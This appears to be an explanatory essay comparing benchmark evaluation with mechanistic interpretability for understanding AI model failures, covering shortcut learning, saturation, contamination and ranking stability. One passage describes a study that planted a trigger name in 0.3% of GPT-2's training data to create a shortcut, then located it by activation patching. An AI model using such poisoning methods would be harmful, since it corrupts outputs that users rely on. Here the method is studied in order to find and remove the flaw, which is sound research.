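# Can behavioural benchmarks give lasting understanding of AI model failures, or does that take mechanistic analysis?

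## What do benchmarks and mechanistic analysis each tell us?

Researchers study AI model failures mainly through behavioural evaluation and mechanistic analysis. In behavioural evaluation, they judge a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. In mechanistic analysis, they examine the internal computation that produces those outputs and alter it to see what changes.

Researchers use both methods because nobody writes the rules that a modern AI model follows. Such a model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the model does well on its training data. Developers choose the procedure and the data but not what the weights end up computing, so they cannot explain a failure by looking up a line of code. Researchers have to infer the reason, and the two methods give them different evidence. The dispute is over which evidence yields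 knowledge that is still correct when the inputs, the model or the training have changed.

### Judging a model by its outputs

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, formally defines the behavioural approach. The model is a function $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, and a behavioural study uses only the input-output pairs $(x, f_\theta(x))$ for inputs $x$ in a finite test set. A test set is a tiny sample of the inputs a model could receive, so any statement about how the model behaves on the rest is an extrapolation.

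A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare many models on one scale. Running one requires little more than the model's answers and an answer key, so it is fast and cheap, and it works on commercial models whose weights are secret. For these reasons, Barez and colleagues call behavioural methods essential for quick development work and for choosing which behaviours to examine more closely.

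Benchmarks become less useful over time as the top models all score near the maximum (saturation) and test items leak into training data (contamination). But even on a new and difficult benchmark, a model can get the right answers by using the wrong rule. An experiment from 2019 remains one of the clearest demonstrations of this.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". MNLI, a standard dataset for training and testing models on this task, has almost 400,000 training pairs. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. Google's language model BERT scored 84% on MNLI's test data after fine-tuning (further training on that one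 task).

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, asked what rule might produce such a score. A model could label the judge-and-actor pair correctly without using any grammar, by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. That rule would be a shortcut, meaning that it gives right answers on the test data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. In MNLI, it usually gives the right answer. Among the training pairs where it applies, 2,158 support it and 261 contradict it.

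So they built HANS, a test set that distinguishes the shortcut from the correct rule. It has 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from thirty templates, and targets word overlap and two narrower versions of it. For each of the three, half of the pairs are entailments, where the shortcut gives the right answer, and half are not, where it gives the wrong one.

| Shortcut | What it assumes | A pair on which it misleads | BERT's accuracy where the shortcut is right | BERT's accuracy where it misleads |
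|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

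Random guessing would score 50% in either column. Three older models did about as badly as BERT or worse. The sentences are somewhat hard for people too. Paid online workers averaged 76%, and linguists 97%. But the workers' mistakes were spread evenly across both halves of the test, while almost all of BERT's were in one half.

This is strong but indirect evidence for a shortcut. McCoy and colleagues predicted a pattern of errors from the rule and found roughly that pattern, but they never observed the rule itself. A model that relied only on word overlap would score 0% on every misleading pair. BERT scored 0% when the subject and object were swapped ("The judge called the lawyer" / "The lawyer called the judge"), but 39% on misleading pairs built around the word "and". The outputs also don't show whether BERT lacked the grammar or had it and didn't apply it. The researchers thought it had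 the grammar, because it could match verbs to their subjects in other tests.

A follow-up experiment showed that models with nearly the same benchmark score can perform very differently on a specific kind of example, and that the score doesn't help predict which will do better on it. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifying layer. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and any two agreed on 93% of the labels on average. On the HANS pairs with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

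Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, then compared the weights of these copies. They blended pairs of copies in varying proportions, $\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B$, and measured the blend's error on ordinary MNLI data. The copies fell into two groups. Blends within a group worked well, while blends across the groups hit a barrier of higher error. The smaller group ignores word order, as a bag-of-words model does. The larger group is sensitive to grammar but leans towards the constituent shortcut, so copies that do well on the overlap pairs tend to do badly on pairs like "If the artist slept". The copies had therefore learned two different rules, both wrong, that the benchmark score did not distinguish. Cases like this motivate the argument that a benchmark score needs a mechanistic explanation.

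### Looking inside

Barez and colleagues set two conditions for calling an analysis mechanistic. It must examine the model's internals, and it must support causal claims by intervention, which means changing something inside the model and observing the output. A correlation between an internal value and a behaviour does not meet the second condition.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These numbers, and those the model later computes from them, are called activations. They change with each input, while the model's weights stay the same. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes how much to draw from each of the others, then copies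 in a weighted mix of what they hold. A layer has several attention heads, which do this side by side with different weightings. The rest of the layer is a block called an MLP, which works on each token separately. Much of the model's factual recall seems to happen there.

The simplest tool for reading activations is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

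To find out what the model uses, researchers intervene, for example by removing a component (ablation) or replacing its activation with one recorded on a different input (patching). In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used both methods to study a shortcut they had planted in GPT-2, a small, old language model. They trained it to label film reviews as positive or negative, and inserted the name of an actor who appeared only with one label into 0.3% of the training reviews. The trained model labelled 77% of ordinary reviews correctly, but its accuracy fell by 33 percentage points when the review named an actor linked to the opposite label.

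That much is a behavioural finding. To locate the shortcut, they ran the model three times:

1. on a positive review containing the name that went with negative reviews;
2. on the same review with a neutral name instead, storing every activation;
3. on the first version again, with one component's activation replaced by the stored one.

If the third run's output differs from the first's, the component carries some of the shortcut's effect. The largest shift came from a single attention head in layer 11, with smaller ones from two heads in layer 10. These heads focus on the actor's name and push the model towards a label before it has processed the rest of the review. A second round of patching traced the input to these heads mainly to the MLP in the first layer.

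A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a particular task. Eshuijs and colleagues tested their proposed circuit by taking reviews with a neutral name and patching in only the circuit's activations from the run with the planted name. On positive reviews, the planted name itself lowers accuracy by 19.5 points, and the circuit alone lowered it by 11, or 57% of the effect. On negative reviews the figure was 69%. Switching off the heads greatly weakened the shortcut and did little other damage. So they had found a real cause and a usable repair, but even in a small model with a planted flaw, roughly a third or more of the shortcut's effect passes through paths outside the circuit.

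Attention heads are coarse units, and single neurons are not much better, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt at a finer unit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a combination of a few "features" from a list much longer than $h$ itself. In its basic form, training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

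where $z$ holds the strength of each feature and $D$ turns those strengths back into an activation. The first term grows when the reconstruction is poor and the second when many features are active at once; $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The hope is that each feature will have one meaning, such as a topic or a tone. Barez and colleagues caution that many of the features may play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

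Mechanistic analysis takes far more resources than running a benchmark. It requires access to the model's weights, computing power and a lot of researchers' time. Most current methods for finding circuits also explain only the choice of a single token, not a long answer.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Researchers use the word "mechanistic" inconsistently. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, the then dominant technique of highlighting the pixels that matter most to an output. The term first appeared in public in 2020, in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers on image models. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) identify four meanings that have emerged since then. The narrow technical meaning covers work that finds the causal steps inside a model that lead from input to output, while the broad technical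 meaning covers any description of a model's activations or weights. The other two meanings are cultural. The label can refer to any work from one research community with roots in AI safety, or to the whole field of interpretability.

Their example of the narrow technical sense is the induction head. Given the sequence "ABABA", a language model predicts "B" because certain attention heads find an earlier "A" and others attend to the token that came after it. Some researchers want an even stricter standard that requires a complete causal path from input to output. The induction-head account would not meet this standard because it does not explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

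The argument depends on which sense of "mechanistic" is used. A probe and the comparison of weights by Juneja and colleagues both count as mechanistic in the broad technical sense, though neither isolates the components that cause an output. If the broad sense were enough, the requirement for mechanistic analysis would be easy to meet and not very interesting. The contested claim is about causes, and the two conditions that Barez and colleagues set correspond to the narrow technical sense.

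### Three tests of lasting understanding

Knowledge of a failure is lasting if it still leads to correct predictions after the inputs, the model or the training change. A finding can hold after one of these changes but not another.

BERT's 84% score on MNLI was a fair guide to its performance on new MNLI sentences but useless for predicting its performance on HANS. The hypothesis that BERT relied on a word-overlap rule did much better, correctly predicting failure on sentences the model had not yet been shown. Findings about internals can also fail on new inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and describes one such failure. Researchers had used a model's activations on chat-formatted text to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did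 not generalise to the same model's activations on ordinary web text.

Findings about one model's behaviour are harder to extend to new models. The claim that BERT treats word overlap as entailment was not equally true even of 100 copies of BERT, and by 2024 it was a poor guide to larger models. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), GPT-4 scored between 94% and 100% on lexical overlap items, though as low as 61% on one group of subsequence items. Other models still fail in the old way. The fine-tuned baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS examples, although it is the correct answer for only half of them.

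A claim about the data has held up better. Researchers had known since 2018 that the wording of the hypothesis alone gives away the label in many MNLI pairs; "not", for example, suggests contradiction. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested whether current models exploit such cues. They assembled 368 new pairs that no model could have seen, some in MNLI's style and some without the best-known cues, then deleted all the nouns. All eight language models kept more of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). With the nouns left in, they scored 93–98% on the cue-free pairs. The models can evidently do the task without the cues but still use them when they are present, and an ordinary MNLI score does not separate that ability from the use of cues. These cues are not the ones that HANS targets. A single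 volunteer checked the label for most pairs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, though the direction was the same in every model.

A change in training can also make a benchmark finding out of date. When McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS, its accuracy rose to about 100% on every part of the test. The finding that BERT fails on HANS no longer held, but the result strengthened their explanation that MNLI contains too few counterexamples to the shortcut, since this implied that adding counterexamples would help. The improvement did not extend reliably to sentences unlike the added data. On comparisons from a separate dataset ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. When the researchers left one type of passive sentence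 out of the added data, BERT scored 0% on that type, probably because it had learned a new shortcut from the passives it did see, namely that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis.

Researchers draw four lessons from cases like this. Some conclude that the tests were at fault, and that behavioural results will last once the test items are fresh, the controls are tight and claims about what a score measures are better supported. Others hold that nobody can predict when a failure will return without finding the mechanism that causes it. A third group expects to predict failures from the training data and objective, without examining the model's internals. A fourth group wants to describe behaviour carefully first, because it thinks a search for mechanisms goes wrong when nobody has established exactly what the model does.

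## How quickly do benchmark results go out of date?

A benchmark score stays true of the model that earned it, as with BERT's 84% on MNLI, but the conclusions people draw from scores can go out of date in three ways. A newer model may beat the score, so it no longer shows the best that models can do. The leading models may score so similarly that the test no longer separates them. Or a model may succeed at something that people had said models could not do, based on earlier low scores. The third way matters most for the study of failures, because readers can easily take a reported failure to mean that models cannot do the task.

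### Scores overtaken within months

The ARC-AGI tests show how much faster benchmark scores now go out of date. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, has released three versions. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model infers a rule from a few solved puzzles and applies it to a new one. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the model is told neither the rules nor the aim and has to work out both by playing. People can solve every game. Humanity's Last Exam is a more conventional test, with difficult questions from many disciplines.

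The earlier figures below come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (a 2026 survey of the series), ARC Prize's review of 2025, Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*, and Phan and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). The later ones come from ARC Prize's results page, ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

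| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Under 20% (until 2024) | 98.5% (five leading models, November 2026) | The earlier figure covers most approaches, not only language models |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) | Commercial models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | Later score on the standard setup; 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
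| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | Later score with tools, so part of the gain may come from the tools |

Models scored poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for five years, but on ARC-AGI-3 for only about six months. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rose abruptly. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post on the models that followed the launch, reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. A trend line through the earlier scores would not have predicted this result.

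Low first scores partly reflect task selection. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure what people can still do and models cannot, and its designers expected to need new versions as that gap moved. Such a test starts near zero because its designers looked for tasks that current models fail, so the starting score is poor evidence of how long the failure will last.

The test setup can affect a score as much as the model does. ARC Prize's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. An alternative setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at best on the standard setup and 99.9% on the alternative. At its "low" reasoning setting, the gap was wider, at 17.5% against 98.0%. Model developers and testers had argued over test setups in August.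 In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that are available to every customer but rules out software custom-made for the benchmark. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models, and the alternative is closer to how a customer would use GPT-6 Astra.

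### Tests that no longer separate the leading models

Benchmark scores can still rank older models after a newer model has done better. Once the benchmark is saturated, its scores can no longer rank models, at least among the best ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that any model has reached. They do not require human-level performance, since models can pass that level and still differ.

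To measure saturation, they take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$ and compare the gap with the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of questions:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

$S$ is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. The researchers count a benchmark as highly saturated if $S$ is 0.7 or above. The effective size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the square root of the number of questions. They chose the square root because a few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, and the raw number would have made those look unsaturated almost regardless of the scores.

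They applied the index to 60 text benchmarks in current use and recorded 14 properties of each that might relate to saturation. Twenty-nine were highly saturated, including 43% of those less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old. Within two years of release, many benchmarks can no longer be used to rank the best models.

The figure of "nearly half" depends heavily on using the square root of the number of questions as $n_{\text{eff}}$. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 88%. With $n_{\text{eff}} = 100$, $S$ is 0.82 and the benchmark counts as saturated. With the full 10,000, $S$ is practically zero, and a standard significance test would also treat the two-point gap as real. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band (out of five), although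 the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed. The index also leaves out the second half of the definition. A benchmark on which the top five models all score 30% would count as saturated, even though a better model could easily score higher.

The study found that a benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Part of the effect of size comes from the formula, which gives a longer test a lower saturation index for the same scores. Benchmarks with open-ended answers resisted saturation no better than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

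Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone is not enough, because developers can still adapt their models to a familiar kind of question without seeing the items. That is plausible, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, but the crowdsourced ones were older overall, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as one of the expert-made tests still unsaturated after long exposure. By November 2026, however, ARC Prize listed five models with exactly 98.5% on the test's original version, which gives $S = 1$. Expert curation may have delayed saturation of that test, but it did not prevent it.

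If a test measures the ability it is said to measure, saturation means that the top models have mastered the task. But models with similar scores can still differ greatly, as the 100 copies of BERT did.

### Scores inflated by leaked questions

Contamination makes a score go stale less visibly, because the score keeps rising while it becomes a weaker measure of ability. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by training small language models, with 34 million to 344 million weights, from scratch on web text with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set added. The test set contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, and a model has to write out its own solution to each problem.

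Models trained on up to about ten copies of the test problems did no better than those trained on clean text. At around 100 copies, scores jumped towards the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, accuracy fell back to the clean models' level, at or near zero. The contaminated models had memorised solutions and learned no mathematics that they could apply to a slightly different problem.

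A single copy had an effect too, though not yet on the answers. For each level of contamination, the researchers fitted a curve relating training compute $C$ to the model's error in predicting the text of the solutions:

$$L(C) = E + C_0\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$E$ is the value that the error approaches with unlimited compute. Almost every model whose training data included one copy of the test already had an error below the $E$ estimated for clean data. If the curve holds at that scale, no amount of training on clean text would have produced an error that low.

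Memorised answers are fragile, and testers can exploit this by making a model's output more random. Language models usually pick each token with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. In models trained on 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of about 40, compared with about 2 at low contamination. This is probably because reciting a solution requires the right token at every step, so one wrong token can derail it. Long solutions were more vulnerable than short ones.

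Later training also changes how much contamination affects scores. Training on more fresh text diluted the effect. Fine-tuning on MATH's training problems improved predictions on the test set for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of it, but worsened them for models that had seen more, apparently because those models lost some of what they had memorised. A model's score can therefore fall even when its ability has improved.

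These models were too small to solve competition problems, so nearly all of their score came from memory. In a large model, both memory and skill contribute to the score, and Schaeffer and colleagues caution that the thresholds may differ. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a somewhat larger model, with 7 billion weights. It averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after fine-tuning on a similar amount of data that included three copies of all six tests. Training on 1.2 million clean examples gave an average of 61.2%, but on one mathematics benchmark the model trained on the leaked copies scored higher, at 44.5% compared with 37.5%.

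Outsiders usually cannot see what a commercial model was trained on, and developers often don't report how much of it overlaps with test data. A study cited in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) found that developers had reported this overlap for only 9 of 30 models. The same review describes an indirect test by Narayanan and Kapoor in 2023, in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming-contest problems published before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) gives a similar example from a science benchmark, on which GPT-4 answered 65% of the fixed, public physics questions correctly and 26% of freshly generated ones.

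SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of programming ability for about a year and a half, until contamination and faulty questions ended its usefulness. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having software engineers filter out bad tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three reviewers for each task. Each of its 500 tasks is a real problem report from an open-source Python project, and the model writes a fix without seeing the tests used to judge it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

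The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark). For example, one set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A model that solved every task except the faulty ones would score about 84%, so the leading model was already within a few points of the practical limit.

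GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the task description doesn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes in its written reasoning. When OpenAI prompted models from three companies to recall the tasks, models from all three reproduced the original fixes or details of the task text for some of them. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points of the score came from recall, but with the top score so close to the limit, even a small contribution would make the last few points of progress impossible to interpret.

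### Claims about what models cannot do

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it predicted that AI would remain less efficient than people, and that even a model that solved a game might need far more moves than a person. To set a human baseline, it tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize itself reported that its prediction had failed. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* had concluded more broadly, from an early version of the same test, that even systems good at fixed puzzles lack the capacity for autonomous learning that is central to human intelligence. As a general statement about AI systems, that conclusion also held for only about six months.

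Smaller models still fail on ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% on it, compared with 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. A claim that "models cannot do this" needs to include the model's name and a date, and the Astra results suggest it should also include the setup.

An older case is more instructive because it concerned a trend and came with explanations. Language models generally improve as developers make them larger and train them for longer. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which they get worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners out of 99 submissions. In one, the model has to complete a famous quotation with a different ending from the usual one. In another, it has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. In a third, it has to answer a question using a new meaning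 for a familiar symbol, such as π set to 462. People agreed with the answer key on these tasks at least 98% of the time. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to write the familiar quotation, correct the spelling or use the old meaning.

The organisers tested models whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. They also held out several private Anthropic and DeepMind model series so that contestants could not tailor a task to the quirks of one family. Most of the winning trends held across most families, which made the finding well replicated by the standards of behavioural evaluation.

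On most tasks, the trend did not continue at the next size up. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on only four. With a single worked example in the prompt, performance on those four also turned upwards or levelled off.

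Models can still do badly on a task after its scaling trend reverses. On several of the six tasks, PaLM's largest version was still no better than its smallest, and GPT-4 still corrected the spelling mistake in an example that McKenzie and colleagues give. So the observation that language models sometimes follow a familiar pattern against instructions held up longer than the claim that this gets worse with scale.

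McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes for the falling scores, including a stronger tendency to repeat memorised text and an easier "distractor" task that a model can mistake for the real one. Wei and colleagues extended the distractor idea to explain the reversal. They suggested that small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the distractor and so get the real task wrong, and large ones can ignore the distractor. They called this speculative and did not test it. The explanation fits any curve that falls and then rises, but it doesn't predict the size at which a curve will turn, or which six of the 11 tasks would reverse. Predicting these would require measuring a model's tendency to do each task separately from its final score.

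### What more benchmarks can repair

The usual response to an outdated benchmark is to build a new one, and this works for some purposes. A harder test can separate models again. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is less than 18 points behind GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-2 but 94 points behind it on ARC-AGI-3. Older models also cannot have been trained on the new questions, and a larger suite can cover languages and kinds of task that are underrepresented in existing tests.

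But a new benchmark can have the same faults as the one it replaces. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If so, sound tasks could account for at most about 70 points of the top score, and roughly ten points must have come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. Both benchmarks took their tasks from the history of software projects, where engineers write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the model never sees.

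New tests may also add less information than their number suggests. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 publications critical of benchmarks, including a study which found that scores on many popular safety benchmarks rise and fall with general ability. A developer who adds several of these benchmarks to a suite is largely measuring the same thing again. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that most of the useful information in an ageing benchmark lies in the few questions that are still hard and have not leaked, and an average over many such benchmarks gives those questions little weight because it includes thousands that every leading model gets right.

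Fodor makes a more general objection. Practising for an IQ test raises people's scores but makes those scores worse predictors of how they do at anything else. Developers can fit a model to a test far more closely than a teacher can coach a student, so each new benchmark that matters commercially becomes another target. Fodor concludes that scores are not reliable evidence of general ability, and prefers deliberately difficult variations on a task and studies of model internals. The argument about incentives still applies, but much of Fodor's evidence for the weakness of language models ages as benchmark scores do, because it consists of tests on particular models (BERT, ChatGPT and GPT-4). On one set of false-belief puzzles, for example, GPT-4 scored zero on two variants and almost 100% on others.

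Eriksson and colleagues' review criticises benchmarks for, among other things, giving little information about how models make mistakes. It gives the example of an image classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but was actually detecting chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains from the training data. Testing it on more X-rays of treated patients would only have confirmed the high score. A test on X-rays without drains exposes the problem, but someone has to suspect the drains before they can build that test.

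The same difficulty arises when a model does well. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called GPT-6 Astra impressive after its near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 result. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says that the key question is how robust its ability is, and that not knowing how the system works makes it harder to judge what it can and cannot do. Another benchmark could test that robustness on the variations its designers think of.

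## Can better measurement make benchmark results last?

A benchmark's scores go out of date quickly, but its ranking of models may last longer. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts that developers overfit to benchmarks and that a model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. But the order of the models often stays the same, and Hardt concludes that rankings, not scores, are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

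### Rankings that outlast scores

The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was the main test of image recognition in the 2010s. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on newly collected photographs of the same classes of object. Accuracy fell by 11–14%, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. This was a fairly easy test, since the new photographs came from the same source as the old ones. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) ran a much harder test, using a dataset they built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible.

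ImageNot is the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images in each, but the two have no classes in common. ImageNet has 147 kinds of dog, while ImageNot's classes were chosen to be unrelated to one another. People checked ImageNet's labels, but software chose ImageNot's images from the web by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, so many of ImageNot's labels are wrong. A neural network could learn to tell with 97% accuracy which dataset an image came from.

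Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine network designs on ImageNot from scratch, starting with AlexNet, the 2012 design that began the deep learning boom. They already knew how the designs ranked on ImageNet, so they gave each one the same tuning budget to keep themselves from adjusting a design until it reached its expected rank. The designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. Accuracy was roughly 40% to 60% on ImageNot, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both. The designs' improvements over AlexNet on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99.

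A field that had used ImageNot would therefore probably have picked the same designs. But this result applies to designs that researchers retrain for each dataset, not to how a finished model performs on unfamiliar inputs. Rankings also become less reliable among the strongest models. When *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models against better labels, the old and new scores agreed closely for the weaker models but less closely for the stronger ones.

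For the study of failures, the bigger problem is that a ranking can show that one model makes fewer mistakes than another, but not which mistakes each one makes. The 100 copies of BERT, for example, had nearly the same scores on MNLI even though they failed in different ways.

### Unequal preparation for the test

Rankings of language models are less stable than ImageNet rankings. Hardt attributes this to the fact that ImageNet models all trained on the same data, whereas each language model trains on its own huge collection of web text, which outsiders usually cannot inspect. One model's training data may include far more examples of the kind of question in the test, so a weaker model can outrank a better one. This differs from contamination because the training data need not include any of the actual test questions.

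Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect in 56 language models. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted this equation:

$$A = \alpha\,\max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

$A$ is a model's accuracy and $C$ is the computing power used to train it. Below the threshold $c_e$, a model does no better than guessing, and its accuracy is $r$. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

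The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved 21.

They also produced the gap on purpose. They fine-tuned some of the older models on the practice material, which gave those models a lead of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K over the versions without it. Giving both groups further practice removed the lead. This is good evidence that practice can cause gaps of the size they observed, and they obtained it without examining any model's internals.

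Hardt therefore proposes giving every model the same practice before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which took 1,464 fine-tuning runs. They measured how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order, 0 if they agree on half of the pairs, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average τ rose from 0.51 to 0.74. Ignoring ties, this means that the average agreement between two benchmarks rose from about 76% of model pairs to 87%. Even two mathematics benchmarks agreed poorly before the correction (0.56), but they agreed well after it (0.82).

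Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra training is expensive, that many newer benchmarks lack practice material, and that some companies do not let outsiders fine-tune their models. They also tested only models with fewer than 14 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

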